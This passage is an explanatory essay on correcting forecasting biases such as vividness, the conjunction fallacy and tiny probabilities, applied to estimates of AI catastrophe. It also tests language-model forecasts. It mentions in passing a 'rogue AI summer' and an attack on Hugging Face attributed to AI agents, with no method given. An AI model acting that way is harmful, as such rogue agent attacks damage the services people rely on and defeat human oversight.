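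Since December 2022, the Existential Risk Observatory has measured how often people think of AI as a threat by asking them to list the three events most likely to cause human extinction within 100 years. It counts answers such as "robots" and "computers" as mentions of AI, but not "technology". Its *24% of the US public is now aware of AI xrisk* describes an earlier survey of 300 people. Its *34% of the US public is now aware of AI xrisk* reports that the share mentioning AI had risen by ten percentage points, and tentatively attributes the rise to faster progress in AI and the "rogue AI summer", along with the media attention it received.

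If the later survey also had 300 participants, the true rise could be from about 3 to 17 points. The rise is also hard to attribute to any one event, because AI systems were improving throughout the period and awareness was already growing before the summer.

We could not tell from even a large rise how much probability estimates had changed. A woman who always gave AI a 1% chance of causing extinction might forget to list it one year and include it the next because it was in the news. A man who raised his estimate from 1% to 5% might still leave it off his list if he thought nuclear war, pandemics and climate change were more likely causes.

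To separate the effect of evidence from that of salience, researchers would need to ask the same people for probabilities several times and find out what they knew about the incident. They could also wait to see whether estimates fall back, as demand for flood insurance did in Gallagher's study. Estimates that rose because of what the agents did should stay higher after the headlines stop, unless people learn something reassuring.

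## What can forecasters do to correct for vividness and weirdness?

Someone who raises their estimate of an AI catastrophe after reading about the attack on Hugging Face can't easily tell how much of the increase comes from the evidence and how much from the story. Warning people about this bias may not help. When Lichtenstein and colleagues told participants why they misjudged how common different causes of death are, the participants' estimates did not improve. Researchers have proposed procedures that change how forecasters arrive at a number. A few are supported by good evidence, but most are untested for the gripping and unlikely events where people need them most.

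### Separating the story from the estimate

Tetlock's experts gave inflated estimates after working through detailed stories, so one remedy is to have some people write the scenarios and others estimate the probabilities. *Dark Speculation* (Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues, 2025) proposes a way to do this for AI.

The idea comes from an exercise that the US government sets for insurers. The government describes an imaginary attack, such as a car bomb that spreads radioactive caesium from a particular street corner in Atlanta at 11 a.m. on a particular Tuesday, in a light southwest wind. Insurers then estimate what they would have to pay for damaged property, interrupted business and injured workers.

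In the version for AI, an agency would write a similarly detailed story, for example about a terrorist who uses an AI system to design a nerve agent and spreads it on the New York subway. A separate group of underwriters (people who price risks for insurers) would estimate how likely the event is in a given period and how much damage it would do. The agency would combine their answers with estimates for kinds of disasters that have already happened, publish the results, and write another story.

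For each kind of disaster, the calculation is:

**expected loss per year = expected number of events per year × average loss per event**

Suppose one kind of AI accident has happened about once every ten years and costs $5 billion each time, so its expected loss is $0.5 billion a year. The underwriters give an imagined attack a 1 in 1,000 chance each year and expect it to cost $200 billion, which adds $0.2 billion. An analyst who considers only past events will leave out that $0.2 billion. If the analyst has a 25% chance of thinking of the attack unprompted, the average shortfall is:

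**(1 − 0.25) × $0.2 billion = $0.15 billion**

Carpenter and colleagues measure this shortfall against the underwriters' estimate, not the truth. If the underwriters exaggerate the attack because it is gripping, the formula counts their exaggeration as something the other analyst missed.

Carpenter and colleagues recognise that frightened underwriters could lead a regulator to ban or delay a useful technology. They expect that separating underwriters from the people who write the stories will prevent this, because underwriters who didn't write a story are free to doubt it. But in their mathematics, Carpenter and colleagues assume that underwriters make smaller errors about the frequency of larger disasters. Harris and colleagues' experiments, in which people gave higher probabilities to worse outcomes, are a reason to doubt that. The underwriters also read the same detailed story as everyone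 else, so they could still commit the conjunction fallacy. They might do better to estimate the probability from a one-sentence summary before reading the rest.

Precise details in an attack scenario help insurers calculate losses but make the scenario's probability hard to interpret. The chance of a bomb exploding on a particular corner at a particular minute is practically zero. Insurers need the chance of any similar attack, so they would need to know which details could vary.

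Carpenter and colleagues report no trial of their proposal, and say the best way to find out whether it is useful is to try it. The insurers' exercise doesn't count as a trial, because insurers mainly estimate losses instead of probabilities, and no such bomb has gone off to test their estimates. The stories could still be useful even if the probabilities turned out to be poor. For example, the subway story shows that an AI company might prevent the attack by detecting the terrorist's request.

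In 2001, Anne Duran and Larry Gregory, who helped run the cable television study, recommended using scenarios to get people to accept a forecast, but not to make the forecast. For example, a city that has used river records to estimate a 2% yearly chance of a severe flood could publish a story about such a flood to persuade residents to prepare. The story can't distort the city's estimate, which came first, but it may leave residents thinking the chance is much higher than 2%.

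### Starting from similar cases

A forecaster can also start from a reference class and adjust for what is special about the case. Suppose that countries like the one in question have a coup in 3% of years, and a forecaster then sees a photograph of tanks in its capital. The adjustment should depend on how much more often tanks appear in years with a coup than in years without one, not on how alarming the photograph is. If they appear four times as often, the odds of a coup rise from 3:97 to 12:97, a probability of 11%.

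The best evidence for this advice comes from the Good Judgment Project, a research team that won forecasting tournaments held for American intelligence agencies between 2011 and 2015. Its volunteers estimated the probability of events such as a Russian missile test by a certain date. The project randomly assigned some of them to a course that took at most about an hour and covered reference classes, common biases and how much to change an estimate after new evidence.

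The trained forecasters' squared errors were 6% to 12% lower than the untrained forecasters' in all four years. A 10% improvement would reduce an average squared error of 0.20 to 0.18, which is a modest gain but impressive for an hour of training.

In the first year, another group learned to question their assumptions and imagine best and worst cases. Their forecasts improved by 11%, about as much as the 10% improvement in the group that learned about probability, so imagining scenarios doesn't always make forecasts worse. But this group also learned to make their probabilities add up and to watch for biases, which Tetlock's experts may not have done while absorbed in their scenarios.

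In the fourth year, the trained forecasters recorded which of the principles they had used to explain each forecast. Forecasts explained with a reference class tended to be more accurate, though this may be partly because easy questions often have obvious precedents. The project also didn't test whether its training makes people less sensitive to vivid descriptions.

For strange events, the main difficulty is choosing the reference class. MacAskill and Ord each looked for a neutral starting probability that this is the most influential century, and their numbers differed by a factor of thousands. A forecaster who gets very different answers from several reference classes should be less confident in any one answer, but still has to choose a number.

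### Describing the rival outcomes

Hirt and Markman found that explaining one outcome sways people less if they also explain a plausible alternative. Forecasters can apply this by describing dull outcomes in as much detail as dramatic ones. Spelling out only the ways a war could start, for example, would make war seem more likely.

If a set of outcomes covers every possibility and no two can happen together, their probabilities must sum to 100%. Suppose the correct probabilities for a ceasefire are 10% for a return to war, 60% for a stalemate and 30% for a peace treaty. After hearing a gripping story, a forecaster gives war 40% and gets the other two right. The sum is now 130%, so the forecaster knows at least one estimate is wrong.

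It would be better to reconsider each outcome, starting with the most exciting one, than to divide every estimate by 1.3. Dividing would leave war at 31%, still three times too high, and would lower the two estimates that were correct.

Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022), in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, recommend similar checks across periods and places. Someone might give a war a 3% chance of starting within three years but also a 2% chance of starting in each year that begins in peace. The yearly estimates imply:

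**1 − 0.98³ = 5.9%**

If a forecaster's estimates contradict each other, at least one of them has to change. Karger and colleagues think checking for consistency is especially valuable for extreme events, because nobody can compare the estimates with a long record of outcomes. But someone who thinks a strange disaster is impossible in every year and every place will pass all of these checks.

### Expecting to change your mind

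Estimates should also be consistent with what a person expects to believe later. In *Predictable updating about AI risk*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith (2023) describes how people try a newly released, better AI system, are impressed, and in many cases become much more worried about AI catastrophe. The added worry can be reasonable if the system's abilities surprised them, but it makes less sense if they had expected AI to improve that much.

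The rule is that today's estimate must equal the average of the estimates you expect to give later, each counted by how likely you are to give it. Suppose a man thinks there is an 80% chance that in five years he will put the probability of an AI catastrophe at 20%, and a 20% chance that he will put it at 2%. His estimate today should be:

**0.8 × 20% + 0.2 × 2% = 16.4%**

To see why, imagine 1,000 people in his position whose expectations are correct. Of these, 800 will later face a 20% risk, which means 160 catastrophes. The other 200 will face a 2% risk, which means 4 more. That makes 164 catastrophes among 1,000 people, so each person faces a 16.4% risk today.

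Someone who estimates 2% today can think there is at most a 10% chance that he will estimate 20% or more in five years, since a higher chance would push the average of his possible future estimates above 2%. So if the man says 2% today, he has to either raise his estimate or decide that he is unlikely to become so worried.

People who find a danger too strange to take seriously can test their judgment by asking whether they expect to see something that would convince them. For example, a woman may accept that AI systems will probably become far more capable, but think the danger will feel real only when she sees such systems. If she expects seeing them to convince her, she should be nearly as worried now.

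The rule applies only if the later estimates are reasonable responses to evidence. If the man expects to reach 20% because he plans to watch a frightening film, he has no reason to say 16.4% today. He should plan not to let the film change his estimate. People therefore need to ask why they expect to change their minds before they apply the rule.

Estimates can also move steadily in one direction without breaking the rule. Someone who gives a war a 10% chance of starting this year will probably lower that estimate a little every month because less time is left. These small expected drops balance the small chance that a war will start and the estimate will jump to 100%.

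### Probabilities below 1%

All these checks assume that people can express what they believe. The Forecasting Research Institute's survey got medians of 2% and 1 in 30 million for the same risk, which makes that assumption doubtful for very small probabilities. Even careful people make mistakes when they write small numbers as decimals. A reader of Carlsmith's essay told him that a stray percent sign had made one of his figures 100 times too small, and he corrected it. The same reader mistakenly wrote that 0.00002 is 1 in 500,000, when it is 1 in 50,000.

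The "1 in X" format avoids decimals. A list of familiar risks can also help, as it did with insect stings, but it can act as an anchor. Forecasters could instead choose a rough range first, such as 1 in 10 to 1 in 100 or 1 in 100 to 1 in 1,000, and then narrow it down. They wouldn't need to know the odds of familiar risks, such as being killed by lightning, but they could still be swayed by where the list of ranges stops.

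Karger and colleagues suggest three other methods. The first is to give people the probability and ask for the outcome. Instead of asking for the chance that a pandemic will kill more than 100 million people, a researcher asks for the death toll that has only a 1% chance of being exceeded, and then for the one that has a 0.1% chance. This avoids suggesting a death toll, but it works only for numerical outcomes, and people still need a sense of what 0.1% means.

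The second method is to break an unlikely event into conditional steps. A forecaster can then estimate probabilities of 1 in 10, 1 in 20 and 1 in 50 instead of a single probability of 1 in 10,000. None of the steps has a very small probability, but forecasters have to watch for the multiple-stage fallacy.

The third correction is to grade forecasts with the logarithmic score. Suppose two forecasters give an event chances of 1 in 1,000 and 1 in a million, and it happens. Their squared errors are almost identical, at 0.998 and 0.999998. Their logarithmic penalties are 6.9 and 13.8, so the second forecaster's penalty is twice as large. Someone who called the event impossible would get an infinite penalty, which no later forecasts could offset. But if the event doesn't happen, as is usual for an event with a 1 in 1,000 chance, both scores barely distinguish the two forecasters.

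Karger and colleagues want forecasters to report what they believe and leave policymakers to allow for some errors being more harmful than others. They disagree with people who argue that scoring should penalize underestimates of existential risks more than overestimates because underestimates are more dangerous. Leaving this adjustment to policymakers would also prevent the double safety margin in the example of the dam.

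#### Practice and quick feedback

Forecasters improve with feedback, but they get none on forecasts about the next century. Karger and colleagues suggest practising in simulated worlds, including some where change is gradual and others where it is self-reinforcing. Researchers can run a simulation thousands of times, so even rare disasters happen often enough to check people's estimates. But Karger and colleagues acknowledge that skills learned on one kind of problem often don't carry over to another.

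Karger and colleagues also propose reciprocal scoring, in which two teams of proven forecasters each predict the other's median estimate. The teams can learn their scores within days, even on questions about 2100. If the teams can't communicate, each one's best strategy should be to predict what careful forecasters would conclude, which ought to be close to its own best estimate. They cite earlier work in which these scores closely matched ordinary accuracy on short-range questions.

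Reciprocal scoring can't detect a bias that both teams share. If all the forecasters think superintelligence sounds absurd, each team will correctly predict that the other will give it a low probability, and both will score well. Karger and colleagues regard such scores as imperfect substitutes for accuracy and say their own figures for how much these methods would help are guesses.

### Were tournaments built for rare disasters?

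Nassim Taleb, who wrote *The Black Swan*, and his colleagues object that forecasting tournaments are the wrong tool for extreme events. In 2022 they called research on superforecasters a "masquerade". Tetlock, Lu and Mellers, in *False Dichotomy Alert*, reply that the tournaments were never meant to measure extreme risks. The intelligence agencies wanted better answers to short-range questions and chose events that experts gave a 10% to 90% chance of happening.

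A forecaster who can tell 30% from 40% may have no idea whether a disaster has a chance of 1 in 1,000 or 1 in a million. Tetlock and colleagues concede that nobody has tested whether their methods produce teams that can judge such risks, and that there are good statistical reasons to expect the methods to help less as events become rarer. The gains of 6% to 12% from training are therefore weak evidence that an hour's training would improve estimates of the risk of human extinction.

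Tetlock and colleagues give an example that shows skill is of limited use when real threats are rare, although they use it to make a different point. In their rough approximation, when both groups raise the alarm for 84% of real threats, superforecasters also raise it for 50% of harmless ones and ordinary forecasters for 67%. If only 1 in 1,000 possible threats is real, superforecasters would raise about 600 false alarms for every correct one, and ordinary forecasters about 800. A government could hardly act on every alarm from either group.

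Taleb and his colleagues would rather accept false alarms than miss a disaster that could spread through a whole system. Tetlock and colleagues answer that nobody can prepare for every threat, so people who want precautions still have to decide which threats are plausible enough to act on. Otherwise, anyone could stop a technology, such as genetically modified crops or the Large Hadron Collider, by inventing a frightening story about it. This is a good reason to keep estimating small probabilities, but it doesn't show that anyone can estimate them accurately.

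### Do language models share the problem?

Language models' forecasts depend on how the question is asked, but tests don't show that stories consistently raise their estimates. Lu (2025), in *Evaluating LLMs on Real-World Forecasting Against Expert Forecasters*, asked 12 models about real events, both directly and by having them write a script in which two famous forecasters discuss what happened. The script made 11 of the 12 less accurate, and raised the squared error of OpenAI's o3 from 0.135 to 0.199. But with the script, two Claude models underestimated some events, giving about a 50% chance to events that happened 80% of the time. Cho and Koshiyama (2026), in *OptimismBench*, asked 16 models for the probability that something would succeed and, separately, that it would fail. For 14 of the models, the two answers summed to more than 100% on average, by 4 to 17 points. Cho and Koshiyama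 call this optimism, but a model that overestimates whichever outcome it is asked about would get the same result. A warning about optimism lowered one model's estimates by only 3.6 points. Adding one sentence, such as a note that a company's founder had ten years of experience, moved two models' estimates by 7 to 15 points, though some of that shift may be reasonable because experience is relevant. Five models committed the conjunction fallacy on at most 10% of the test questions. Forecasters who use a language model can therefore ask plainly, ask about the opposite outcome too, and check that the two answers sum to 100%.
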